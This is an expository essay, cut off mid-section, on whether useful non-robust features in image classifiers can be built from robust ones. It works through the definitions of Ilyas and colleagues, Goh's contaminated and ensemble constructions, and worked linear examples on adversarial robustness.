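# Whether useful non-robust features can be built from robust features

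## What robust and non-robust features are

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The input is usually a photograph. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but the model assigns it to another class, often with high confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) fooled GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, by shifting the values in a photograph by .007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

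Researchers have long disputed why such small changes have such large effects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain faint patterns that predict the label, that networks learn these patterns, and that an attacker can reverse them without visibly altering the image. They called these patterns non-robust features, but the mathematical definition they gave turned out to cover more than such patterns.

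### Attacks and training

An attacker with no limits could paint a dog over the cat, so researchers set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Under the L∞ norm, no single value in the image may change by more than ε. Under the L2 norm, ε limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, so the attacker can spread the change thinly or concentrate it on a few pixels. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each represented by 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues used an L2 budget of 0.5 on it. Spread evenly, that budget changes each number by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

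The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at the original image. At each step, the algorithm computes how the model's error depends on each pixel value, then changes the pixels slightly to raise the error, or to lower the error for a chosen wrong class. If the changed image falls outside the permitted region, the algorithm moves it to the nearest point inside.

PGD finds a bad change, but not necessarily the worst one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. They found that the final errors clustered closely, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They could not rule out isolated points with much larger errors. *Adversarial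 Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple reason why tiny changes to an input can be enough to change a model's output. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is m, and an attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total increases by εmn. The total change therefore grows with n, even though each input value changes by only ε. This leaves open whether the weights follow anything real in the images, which is what the later disagreement is about.

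Standard training adjusts a model's parameters θ to make its average error, or loss, on the training data as small as possible. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the calculation:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its label, L the loss and δ (delta) any change within the budget. In practice, PGD is used to attack the current model on the training images, and the model then learns from the attacked versions. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues measured 95.25% accuracy for a network with standard training, 4.49% when an attacker had an L2 budget of 0.25, and 0.0% at a budget of 0.5. Their adversarially trained network scored 90.83% on clean images and 70.90% at the larger budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, using an L∞ budget of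 8/255. Under attack, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 0.7% with standard training and from 87.8% to 61.6% with adversarial training. In these two experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by between four and seven points, which is consistent with it making networks give up signals that help.

### The definitions

Ilyas and colleagues set out their definitions for two classes, so every input x has a label y of +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a real number. They shift and scale it so that its mean over the data is zero and its variance is one:

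$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = 1$$

The function could measure how furry an image is, or some property no one has a word for. Features are scaled because multiplying one by ten would otherwise make it look ten times as predictive.

The usefulness of a feature is the average of label times feature value:

$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,]$$

Because of the scaling, this number lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 only if the feature always equals the label, and 0 if the two are uncorrelated. If it is negative, −f is a useful feature.

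Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Δ(x) is the set of permitted changes to x, and inf is the lowest value those changes can produce. The attacker knows the image and its label and may choose a different change δ for each image. Leaving the image unchanged is permitted, so a feature's robust usefulness can never exceed its usefulness.

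A robust feature is a useful feature whose robust usefulness is positive. A useful non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero and a robust usefulness below zero. A feature whose correlation with the label drops from 0.8 to 0.1 under attack therefore still counts as robust. It would be non-robust only if the attack could reverse the correlation. A feature can also be robust at one attack budget ε and non-robust at a larger one. For problems with more than two classes, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a corresponding rule, in which a feature for one class is non-robust if the attack leaves it correlated with a different class.

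Suppose each input consists of two values, cats and dogs are equally common, and an attacker can move each value by at most 0.1. The first value is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, an example that the same six researchers use in their replies to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). The second value is a faint mark, 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. A feature that reads off the first value has usefulness 1 and robust usefulness 0.9. Multiplying the second value by 20 gives a feature of unit variance, also with usefulness 1. But this multiplies the attacker's change too, so a shift of 0.1 becomes a shift of 2, and the robust usefulness is 1 − 2 = −1. Both features predict the label perfectly on unmodified data, but an attacker can make the second one predict the wrong label every time. Ilyas and colleagues note that some earlier theoretical work on fragile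 classifiers used much the same device, a weak signal that encodes the true label in every input.

A classifier, in this framework, takes a set F of features, gives each a weight, adds a constant b, and outputs the sign of the total:

$$C(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f \in F} w_f\, f(x)\Big)$$

A neural network fits the description if we treat the outputs of its second-to-last layer as the features, because the final layer does little more than compute weighted sums of them.

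The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is the negative average of y times that total. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so with equally common classes the loss works out as

$$-\sum_{f \in F} w_f\, \rho(f)$$

Usefulness is the only property of a feature that appears in it. In the example above the loss is −(w₁ + w₂), and the faint mark earns as much weight as the plain signal. With an attacker in the calculation, the loss for non-negative weights becomes −(0.9w₁ − w₂). Now every bit of weight on the mark makes matters worse, and adversarial training removes it. (A linear loss like this has no minimum unless something limits the weights. Ilyas and colleagues chose it for simplicity and say that the usual losses can take its place.)

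### Bugs and features

Engstrom and colleagues use these definitions to distinguish two possible sources of adversarial examples. The first is a bug, where the model puts heavy weight on something that has no bearing on the class of new images, such as an accident of the training sample, and an attacker exploits it. The second is a signal that does predict the label in images the model has never seen, which the attacker flips. They claim that adversarial examples do arise in the second way, and that standard attacks such as PGD flip these predictive signals. Their main evidence is that networks trained only on adversarial images, relabelled with the class the attack targeted, classified ordinary images far better than chance.

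Many earlier explanations, including overfitting and the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, treated adversarial examples as aberrations, which suggests that better-behaved models might not have them. But if the attacker is flipping signals that really predict the label, training for accuracy alone will keep reintroducing the weakness, because those signals raise accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design. The feature account offers an explanation, since two networks trained on the same kind of data would tend to learn the same signals.

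Engstrom and colleagues list "Adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the things they do not claim, and they accept that overfitting, for instance, can produce adversarial examples by itself. They also say that network design matters as well as data, because a dataset may hold a fragile signal that only some designs can learn. Nakkiran (2019) went further in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* and constructed bug-type attacks against real networks.

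Crawford and colleagues have since tried to measure the proportions. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with standard training and checked how much each successful attack changed the average output of four other networks, trained the same way from different random starting points. If the average hardly changed, they classed the attack as a bug of the first network. At an L∞ budget of 3/255, 39.6% of successful attacks changed the average by less than a tenth of the typical gap between clean images of the two classes concerned. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. By this measure, bugs are common among weak attacks but very rare at 8/255, a budget that researchers often use. The measure assumes that anything the other networks also respond to is a property of the data, so it would count a defect shared by all five networks as a feature. Crawford and colleagues think there is probably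 no sharp line between bugs and features.

### What the definition lets in

The claim concerns fragile signals that predict the label. The formal definition is looser, in two ways.

The definition counts every function as a feature. Nakkiran considers it vacuous because it implies that every data distribution has non-robust features, and that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. One can build such a counterpart by keeping the robust function's values wherever real images fall and reversing them at points that no real image occupies but an attacker can reach. The counterpart is exactly as useful as the original but fails under attack, even though the data are unchanged.

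Some later work defines features more narrowly. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024), a feature is the output of a single unit in the layer before the classifier. Ilyas and colleagues use the same layer when their experiments need features from an actual network. The narrower definition excludes functions that no network computes, but it still counts a combination of many patterns as one feature if a single unit adds them up.

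The definition is also loose because it tests a function as a whole. The formulas contain f(x) and f(x+δ), the outputs before and after the attack, but nothing about how the function computes them. It could measure one pattern or the sum of fifty. If one part of a sum makes it useful and another makes it fragile, the sum can be a useful non-robust feature even though neither part is one. Most readers would instead take the theory to be about what an image contains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) restates the theory of Ilyas and colleagues in this way, saying that each image is made up of robust features, which people can perceive, and non-robust features, which they cannot, and that both are useful for classification.

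Suppose a feature is the sum of a robust signal that predicts the label and a fragile signal that predicts nothing, and an attacker can reverse the sum by changing only the fragile signal. By the definition, this feature may well be useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part carries no information about the label. Goh (2019) raised this case against Ilyas and colleagues in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*. It raises the question of whether the fragile features of trained networks, if such mixtures qualify, are anything more than robust features with something useless mixed in.

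## The objection: a robust feature mixed with a useless one

In August 2019, three months after Ilyas and colleagues posted their paper, the online journal Distill published six invited comments on it, with replies. Gabriel Goh, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote two of the comments. According to *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), he was sceptical at first, but he rebuilt the datasets of relabelled adversarial images himself and got the same results. His objection in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* is therefore to the definition, and he came to it by asking what a useful non-robust feature would look like. Such features occur even in linear models, so he looked for them there, where a few lines of algebra show everything an attacker can do.

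### Robust usefulness of a linear feature

If the vector a holds the weights of a linear feature, the weighted total of the input values is aᵀx, also written a·x. Goh assumes that the inputs average zero and divides the total by its standard deviation, which gives the feature the unit variance that the definition requires:

$$f(x) = \frac{a^\top x}{\|a\|_\Sigma}, \qquad \|a\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{a^\top \Sigma a}, \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$$

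The matrix Σ records how the input values vary together across the data. The data-weighted norm ‖a‖_Σ is simply the standard deviation of a·x.

Now let an attacker add a change δ of size at most ε. Because f is linear, f(x+δ) = f(x) + f(δ). The part that involves x does not depend on the attacker's choice, so it comes out of the infimum:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] + \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \frac{y\,a^\top\delta}{\|a\|_\Sigma}\Big]$$

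The label y in the last term makes no difference. It is either +1 or −1, and an attacker who may add δ may also subtract it, so the lowest reachable value is the same for both classes. What remains is to find the lowest value of aᵀδ within the budget. That value is −ε‖a‖\*, where ‖a‖\* is the dual norm of a, defined as the most that a change of size one can add to a·x. So

$$\text{robust usefulness} = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \epsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

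The first term on the right is ordinary usefulness, the correlation with the label. The second is a fragility penalty that does not involve the label.

The dual norm depends on how the attacker's budget is measured. Under an L2 budget, it is the Euclidean length of a, and the best attack moves the input directly along a or against it. Under an L∞ budget, it is the sum of the absolute weights, because the attacker can move every value by the full ε in whichever direction helps the attack. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the L∞ case from Hölder's inequality. Multiplying this sum by ε gives Goodfellow's εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of weights.

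The norm in the denominator measures how much a·x varies across ordinary data. If a·x hardly varies, scaling the feature to unit variance magnifies the attacker's change, as with the faint mark in the cat-and-dog example. The penalty is therefore the amount the attacker can change a·x, divided by the amount a·x ordinarily varies.

For a neural network, the formula holds only approximately, with a gradient in place of the fixed weights. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that a small attack raises the loss at a point by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient there, and reports that this estimate closely matches experiments. The gradient changes from image to image, so the damage does too, whereas the damage to a linear feature is the same for every image.

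Multiplying the formula through by ‖a‖_Σ shows that a linear feature has negative robust usefulness exactly when E[y aᵀx] is smaller than ε‖a‖\*. With an L2 budget, two equally common classes and a weight vector of length one, E[y aᵀx] is half the distance between the class averages along a, so the attacker can reverse the correlation if the averages are less than 2ε apart in that direction. The noise around the averages affects how useful the feature is, but not the sign of its robust usefulness.

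### Trucks and frogs

Goh applied this to the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. He used the singular vectors of the data as his set of features. These are patterns of pixel weights at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The first patterns in photographs tend to be broad and smooth, such as a light top half over a dark bottom half. Later ones alternate rapidly between neighbouring pixels, and the pictures vary little along them.

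Goh plotted each singular vector by the logarithms of its usefulness and robustness. For a singular vector of length one under an L2 attack, the penalty is ε/λ, where λ is the standard deviation of the data along that vector, so he could read robustness from λ. The high-frequency patterns were both less robust and less useful, and he found the region for useful but fragile features conspicuously empty.

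A vector is strictly non-robust when its usefulness times λ is below ε, and some of the high-frequency vectors may meet this condition. But a useful non-robust feature must also have a usefulness clearly above zero, which these vectors lack. The plot covers only one pair of classes and one way of decomposing the data, so it cannot show that useful non-robust features are rare in general. Goh found two ways to build a useful non-robust feature from the plotted vectors, none of which is both useful and non-robust on its own.

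### An ensemble of weak signals

His first construction discards every singular vector above a chosen level of robustness and adds up the rest, each with its sign set so that it points towards the correct label:

$$a = \sum_i \operatorname{sign}\big(\mathbb{E}[y\,a_i^\top x]\big)\,a_i$$

He then scales the result to unit variance. This ensemble feature is useful although no single ingredient is. Suppose the sum has k ingredients, each with usefulness r and standard deviation λ. Singular vectors are uncorrelated over the data, so their variances add and the standard deviation of the sum is λ√k. The signs line up their correlations with the label, so these add to krλ. Dividing this by the standard deviation gives a usefulness of r√k. The length of the summed weight vector is also √k, so the penalty is ε√k/(λ√k), or ε/λ, the same as for each ingredient alone. A hundred vectors with a usefulness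 of 0.05 each therefore make a feature with a usefulness of 0.5 that is as fragile as each of them.

Goh took the idea from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). In that paper's artificial task, one coordinate equals the label y with a fixed probability, say 95%. Each of d further coordinates follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η (eta) is small. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak coordinate matches the label about 51% of the time, but the sign of their average matches it about 99.9% of the time. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak coordinate towards the wrong label. The average then has the distribution it would normally have for the other class, so its sign matches the true label about 0.1% of the time.

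Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in that task, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy under this attack. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate is safe from the attack, but its accuracy cannot exceed 95%, and any further accuracy must come from the weak coordinates.

Goh called the ensemble the construction closest in spirit to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The history supports this, since four of the five people who wrote the 2018 paper also wrote the 2019 one, and Ilyas and colleagues say they based their framework loosely on the earlier setting. More importantly, the fragile directions in an ensemble carry information about the label, so an attacker who reverses the sum reverses evidence that was correct on the original image.

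### A contaminated feature

Goh's other construction needs only two ingredients, a robust feature that predicts the label and a fragile one that predicts nothing. He slides between them with a number α between 0 and 1:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{non-robust}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{robust}}$$

After scaling, he found to his surprise that some of these mixtures are useful and non-robust. The Distill overview calls them contaminated features.

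The following example uses invented numbers and is not from Goh's comment. Each input has two coordinates:

$$x_1 = y + 0.5n, \qquad x_2 = 0.05z$$

The noise terms n and z are independent standard normals, the labels +1 and −1 are equally common, and the attacker can change the input by at most 0.5 in L2 norm. The coordinate x₁ follows the label with moderate noise, while x₂ is small and unrelated to the label.

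The variance of x₁ is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118. Its usefulness is 1/1.118 = 0.894. Subtracting the penalty of 0.5/1.118 = 0.447 leaves a robust usefulness of 0.447, so x₁ is robust by a wide margin. The usefulness of x₂ is zero. Scaling x₂ to unit variance multiplies it by 20, and the attacker's 0.5 becomes 10, so its robust usefulness is −10.

Now take x₁ + 3x₂, which corresponds to α = 0.25. Its variance is 1.25 + 9 × 0.0025 = 1.2725, and its standard deviation is 1.128. The weight vector (1, 3) has length √10, or 3.162. So

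$$\text{usefulness} = \frac{1}{1.128} = 0.886, \qquad \text{robust usefulness} = 0.886 - 0.5 \times \frac{3.162}{1.128} = -0.515$$

The mixture predicts the label nearly as well as x₁ does, and an attacker can reverse it. Other weights on x₂ give a range of outcomes:

| Weight on x₂ | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.262 |
| 2 | 0.891 | −0.105 |
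| 3 | 0.886 | −0.515 |
| 10 | 0.816 | −3.286 |

The sign changes at a weight of √3, about 1.73, by which point usefulness has fallen by less than 0.003. The two columns move so differently because usefulness depends on how much variance x₂ adds, while fragility depends on its weight. A coordinate that varies very little can have a large weight and still add almost no variance.

The sign of x₁, as a classifier, is right 97.7% of the time on clean data and 84.1% under attack. The sign of x₁ + 3x₂ is right 97.2% on clean data and 13.3% under attack.

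The attacker's best move against the mixture shifts x₁ by 0.158 and x₂ by 0.474, both away from the correct label. The shift in x₂ accounts for nine tenths of the change in the sum. After the attack, x₁ still points toward the correct label on average, at 0.842 instead of 1. But x₂ moves by more than nine of its standard deviations, to values it practically never takes in real data. The attack therefore leaves the evidence about the label mostly intact and outweighs it by changing x₂, which carries no information about the label.

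### Would a network learn such a mixture?

A learner that could weight the two coordinates separately would gain nothing from x₂. Under the linear loss of Ilyas and colleagues, putting weight on x₂ does not change the loss, and in the example it slightly lowers accuracy. One could therefore dismiss the contaminated feature as a curiosity that someone has to build by hand.

There is some evidence that networks build similar mixtures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero unless their input is positive. In their artificial data, each example is a sum of core patterns, whose sign follows the label, and background patterns, which are independent of it. The core patterns suffice for perfect prediction, so using the background cannot improve accuracy. All the patterns are at right angles to one another,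 so a network could respond to the core patterns without responding to the background. Zhang and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, makes the units pick up background patterns anyway, even with weight decay, which shrinks weights during training.

This happens because units come to respond more to one class than to the other. A unit that is active mainly for positive examples learns mainly from them, and they all contain some background too. The negative examples would cancel the background's contribution to the update, but the unit is inactive for most of them. Units in linear networks do not switch off in this way, and Zhang and colleagues prove that these networks do not show the effect.

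This only partly matches contamination in Goh's sense. Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when the background changes between training and use, and they did not attack their networks with small perturbations. The background patterns in their model also vary about as much as the core ones, whereas Goh's construction needs a useless feature so faint that a small change overwhelms it. Their proof gives reason to doubt that training always keeps useless features from mixing into useful ones, but it does not show that the fragile features of image classifiers arise this way.

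### The damage to the distinction

The theory of Ilyas and colleagues depends on distinguishing bugs from fragile signals that predict the label. In x₁ + 3x₂, the sensitivity to the useless x₂ is a bug by any ordinary standard. Yet the mixture meets the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature, because x₁ makes it correlate with the label. Showing that a network contains useful non-robust features in the formal sense therefore does not show that the fragile part of any of them carries a signal.

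It matters in practice which kind of feature a network has. Removing the fragile part of an ensemble lowers accuracy, and in the task of Tsipras and colleagues no training method can avoid that loss. Removing x₂ from the contaminated feature raises its usefulness from 0.886 to 0.894 and makes it robust. If all non-robust features were contaminated in this way, robustness and accuracy would not conflict, and better training could in principle deliver both. That is close to the view Ilyas and colleagues set out to correct.

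The two kinds also differ in how well attacks should transfer between networks. In an ensemble, the data fix the sign of every weak signal, so classifiers trained on separate samples tend to give each signal a weight of the same sign. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be why adversarial examples transfer. The data do not fix the sign of the weight on x₂, so a second network could learn x₁ − 3x₂. The attack designed for x₁ + 3x₂ would then raise the second network's average score for the correct label from 1 to 2.26, whereas a successful attack would lower it. Contamination could still transfer if something common to their training pushed all networks towards the same sign, but the labels alone would not do this.

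Replacing correlation with another measure does not close the gap. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) rated features by accuracy in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* The neural tangent kernel is a fixed rule for comparing a new image with each training image, and it describes how very wide networks train. They split the kernel's prediction into a sum of parts, treated each part as a feature, and measured its accuracy before and after a one-step L∞ attack. Among the first 100 features for telling cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, they found many that were useful and non-robust on their own, unlike Goh's singular vectors. These features look random to humans.

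As far as Tsilivis and Kempe knew, only Goh had explicitly shown before them that models depend on such features, using simple linear models. Their own demonstration is much closer to real networks, but it does not settle whether the fragile part of each feature carries a signal, because they again measure only accuracy before and after an attack. A contaminated feature can pass that test too. With a weight of 10 on x₂, the mixture in the example is right 92.1% of the time on clean data and almost never under attack. It would also qualify under the multi-class rule in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*.

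Goh described finding a succinct definition that separates the two constructions as an open problem for the field. This is difficult partly because the same function can be split into parts in more than one way. The sum x₁ + 3x₂ splits naturally into a useful robust part, x₁, and a useless fragile part, 3x₂, but it is also the sum of ½x₁ and ½x₁ + 3x₂. In the second split, the fragile part is useful, with a usefulness of 0.864. A definition based on whether the fragile part carries a signal must therefore specify which splits count, and the framework of Ilyas and colleagues, in which any function is a feature, provides no way to choose.

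### What the authors conceded

Engstrom and colleagues, who also wrote the original paper, accepted the point in their reply on Distill. They called the fragile ingredients distractors and agreed that their framework "enables such a scenario". They had written their definitions to describe and predict the outcomes of their experiments, and they left to future research the task of finding a framework that captures non-robust features precisely. They also welcomed Goh's linear features as further evidence that useful non-robust features exist and as a step towards seeing what they look like.

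The authors then added the concession to the paper. In a remark at the end of Section 2 of the arXiv version, they cite Goh and warn that the framework may not match the intuitive notion of a non-robust feature. They use his example of a useful robust feature combined with a useless non-robust one. In both the reply and the remark, they add that the experiments rule out such mixtures even though the definition does not. Goh had already observed that the experiments distinguish his two constructions. The authors conclude that their findings are stronger than their definitions can express, so the defence of the theory now depends on the experiments.

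Both sides were discussing a robust feature mixed with a useless, non-robust one. In the example, x₂ is already non-robust before it is mixed with anything. The concession in the remark covers only this kind of mixture. Neither Goh's comment nor the replies address whether useful non-robust features can arise from robust features alone.

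## Which combinations of robust features stay robust

Adding robust features with positive weights always gives a robust feature, but subtracting one robust feature from another can give a useful non-robust one. Neither Goh nor Ilyas et al. published the derivations below, which need only the 2019 definitions and Goh's formula for linear features. The numbers in the examples are invented.

### Adding robust features

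Write R(f) for the robust usefulness of f. Let f and g be robust features, and let a and b be positive weights. For any input x with label y,

$$\inf_{\delta}\, y\,[\,a f(x+\delta) + b\, g(x+\delta)\,] \;\ge\; a \inf_{\delta} y f(x+\delta) + b \inf_{\delta} y\, g(x+\delta)$$

On the left, the attacker must find a single change that does the most damage to the whole sum. On the right, the attacker may pick a separate change for each feature, which can only do more damage. Averaging over the data gives

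$$R(af + bg) \;\ge\; a R(f) + b R(g) \;>\; 0$$

The sum may not have unit variance, but rescaling it divides R by a positive number, which doesn't change the sign. The argument extends to any number of features and to the multi-class definition that Crawford and colleagues use, in which a feature gives one score per class and only the score for the true class counts.

The attacker must have the same set of permitted changes for both features. If f is robust at an L2 budget of 0.5 and g only at 0.1, the proof guarantees a robust sum only for budgets up to 0.1.

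The proof also depends on measuring robustness by average correlation. Tsilivis and Kempe measure it by accuracy, and count a feature as robust if an attacker cannot drive its accuracy to zero. Suppose two features, f and g, both equal the label y on every clean image. An attacker can push yf from 1 to −3 on half the images and yg from 1 to −3 on the other half, but cannot move both features on the same image. Each feature keeps 50% accuracy under attack, but y(f + g) falls to 1 − 3 = −2 on every image, so the sum has zero accuracy. This does not contradict the proof, because each feature alone has a robust usefulness of −1. A stricter threshold helps only a little. If two features each keep 60% accuracy under attack, they can fail on separate sets of images, and their sum can then be right on only 20%.

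For linear features under an L2 attack, the addition rule has a simple geometric form. Let μ = E[yx]. By Goh's formula, a feature with weight vector a is robust when aᵀμ > ε‖a‖, or equivalently when

$$\cos\theta > \frac{\epsilon}{\|\mu\|}$$

where θ is the angle between a and μ. The robust features therefore fill a cone around μ, and a sum with positive weights lies between its ingredients, so it stays inside. In the earlier example of a contaminated feature, μ was (1, 0) and ε was 0.5, so the cone extended 60 degrees to either side of x₁. That is why x₁ plus a multiple of x₂ stopped being robust at a weight of √3, the tangent of 60 degrees.

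### Subtracting them

Now take two coordinates that both carry the label:

$$x_1 = y + 0.5n, \qquad x_2 = 0.1y + 0.05z$$

As before, n and z are independent standard normals and the labels are equally common. The attacker has an L2 budget of 0.2. Consider the features x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, along with half their difference, which is x₂:

| Feature | Average of label × value, before scaling | Attacker's largest reduction | Robust usefulness before scaling | Robust usefulness after scaling |
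|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1.1 | 0.283 | 0.817 | 0.676 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.9 | 0.283 | 0.617 | 0.599 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.894 |

The first two features are robust by a comfortable margin. The third has a usefulness of 0.894 on clean data, but the attacker can reverse it. Unlike the useless coordinate in the contaminated feature, x₂ predicts the label, so it is the kind of fragile signal that Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. Two robust features can therefore combine to form a useful non-robust one.

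The addition proof does not cover f − g, because an attacker lowers the difference by pushing f down and g up. A guarantee that g stays positive at its lowest does not limit how high it can go.

The trick does not depend on the choice of x₂. Take any robust feature r and any other feature f that the attacker can change by only a finite amount on average. If t is small enough, r + tf and r − tf are both robust, because the amount the attacker can change tf shrinks with t. Half their difference is tf, so every such f, useful or useless, is a rescaled difference of two robust features. If subtraction is allowed, requiring a feature to be built from robust features therefore excludes no such f.

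A learner can improve its accuracy by subtracting one robust feature from another. Suppose a linear classifier receives only x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The most accurate weights are in the proportion 11 to −9, because subtracting cancels most of the noisy x₁ and leaves mostly the cleaner x₂. The resulting classifier, 2x₁ + 20x₂, is right 99.8% of the time on clean data and 49.4% under attack, compared with 98.6% and 94.8% for x₁ + x₂ alone. Its robust usefulness is slightly below zero, even though both features it combines have robust usefulness well above zero.

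The simplest loss in Ilyas and colleagues' framework does not show this effect, because it doesn't account for how features overlap and would give both features positive weights. Ordinary losses do account for the overlap, so a network whose last-layer units are all robust features can still be a fragile classifier if some of the final weights are negative.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports an experiment consistent with this account. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon hypothesised that many non-robust features respond to small parts of patterns that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to unrelated quirks of the dataset. To test this, they trained networks only on adversarial images labelled with the class that the attack targeted, then tested the networks on images rebuilt to keep only what an adversarially trained network represents. If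 the non-robust features were separate from the robust ones, the networks should have done no better than chance.

On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, a network trained with randomly chosen target classes scored 23.4% on images rebuilt from a model trained at an L2 budget of 0.5. But with random targets, the attack can add a faint robust signal for the target class. The researchers therefore trained another network with each class always relabelled as one particular other class, so that the robust content of every training image pointed to a wrong answer, and this network scored 14.3%. On a nine-class set drawn from ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, the scores were 28.6% with random targets and 24.4% with fixed relabelling.

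The margin on CIFAR-10 is small, and at a budget of 1/16 the network with fixed relabelling scored 11.1%. The researchers treat these scores as a lower bound, since the wrong robust signals reduce accuracy. The example above gives a reason to expect some success, because an image that preserves both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ also preserves x₂.

### The same data with a different list of features

Addition can also turn fragile features into a robust one. In the earlier example, x₁ = y + 0.5n, x₂ = 0.05z is useless, and the budget is 0.5. The features x₁ + 3x₂ and x₁ − 3x₂ each have a robust usefulness of −0.515. Their sum is 2x₁, which has a robust usefulness of 0.447 after scaling. The weight vectors of the two original features each lie about 72 degrees from μ, outside the cone and on opposite sides of it.

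If training gave each network its own random sign on x₂, averaging many networks would remove much of the contamination. Averaging would not remove much of an ensemble feature, because the data determine the signs of its weak signals.

Whether a problem has useful non-robust features thus depends on which functions count as features. In the subtraction example, the list x₁, x₂ contains one and the list x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ contains none, although a linear classifier can compute the same functions from either list. If every function counts, as in the 2019 definition, the data contain a useful non-robust feature, but the contaminated features count too.

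*Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* counts only the outputs of a network's units as features. This gives a definite list, but it makes the answer depend on how the network is wired. For example, we can insert a linear layer that replaces two units with their sum and difference, then adjust the final weights to undo the change. The network still gives the same output for every input, and attackers succeed exactly as often, but the number of non-robust units may change.

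Nonlinear combinations make matters worse, because a single robust feature is enough. In the cat-and-dog example from the definitions, the first value is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1. Let t be that value and consider

$$\varphi(t) = \operatorname{sgn}(t)\,\cos\big(10\pi(|t| - 1)\big)$$

The function φ equals 1 at t = 1 and −1 at t = −1, so it agrees with the label on all the data. But it equals −1 at t = 0.9 and 1 at t = −0.9. Its usefulness is 1 and its robust usefulness is −1, although it depends only on a feature with a robust usefulness of 0.9. A linear function of that feature could only rescale it or flip its sign. Nakkiran's fragile counterparts work the same way, by changing a function's values where no real image lies. A network of ReLU units can approximate a curve like φ by giving some units positive weights and others negative ones, so the loss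 of robustness again comes from subtraction.

Even a function that never decreases can turn a robust feature into a non-robust one. Suppose that under attack, the label times the feature value is 10 on a tenth of the images and −1 on the rest. The average is 0.1, so the feature is robust. If we replace the feature with its sign, the average becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the new feature is non-robust. The original feature counts as robust only because of a few large values, and a classifier based on its sign would be wrong on nine out of ten attacked images.

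### Proposed definitions

One way to remove the freedom is to fix the list of features in advance. Tsilivis and Kempe do this with the neural tangent kernel, written Θ. Its values for all pairs of training images form a square matrix, with eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors vᵢ, and each eigenvector gives one feature:

$$f^{(i)}(x) = \lambda_i^{-1}\, \Theta(x, X)^\top v_i\, v_i^\top Y$$

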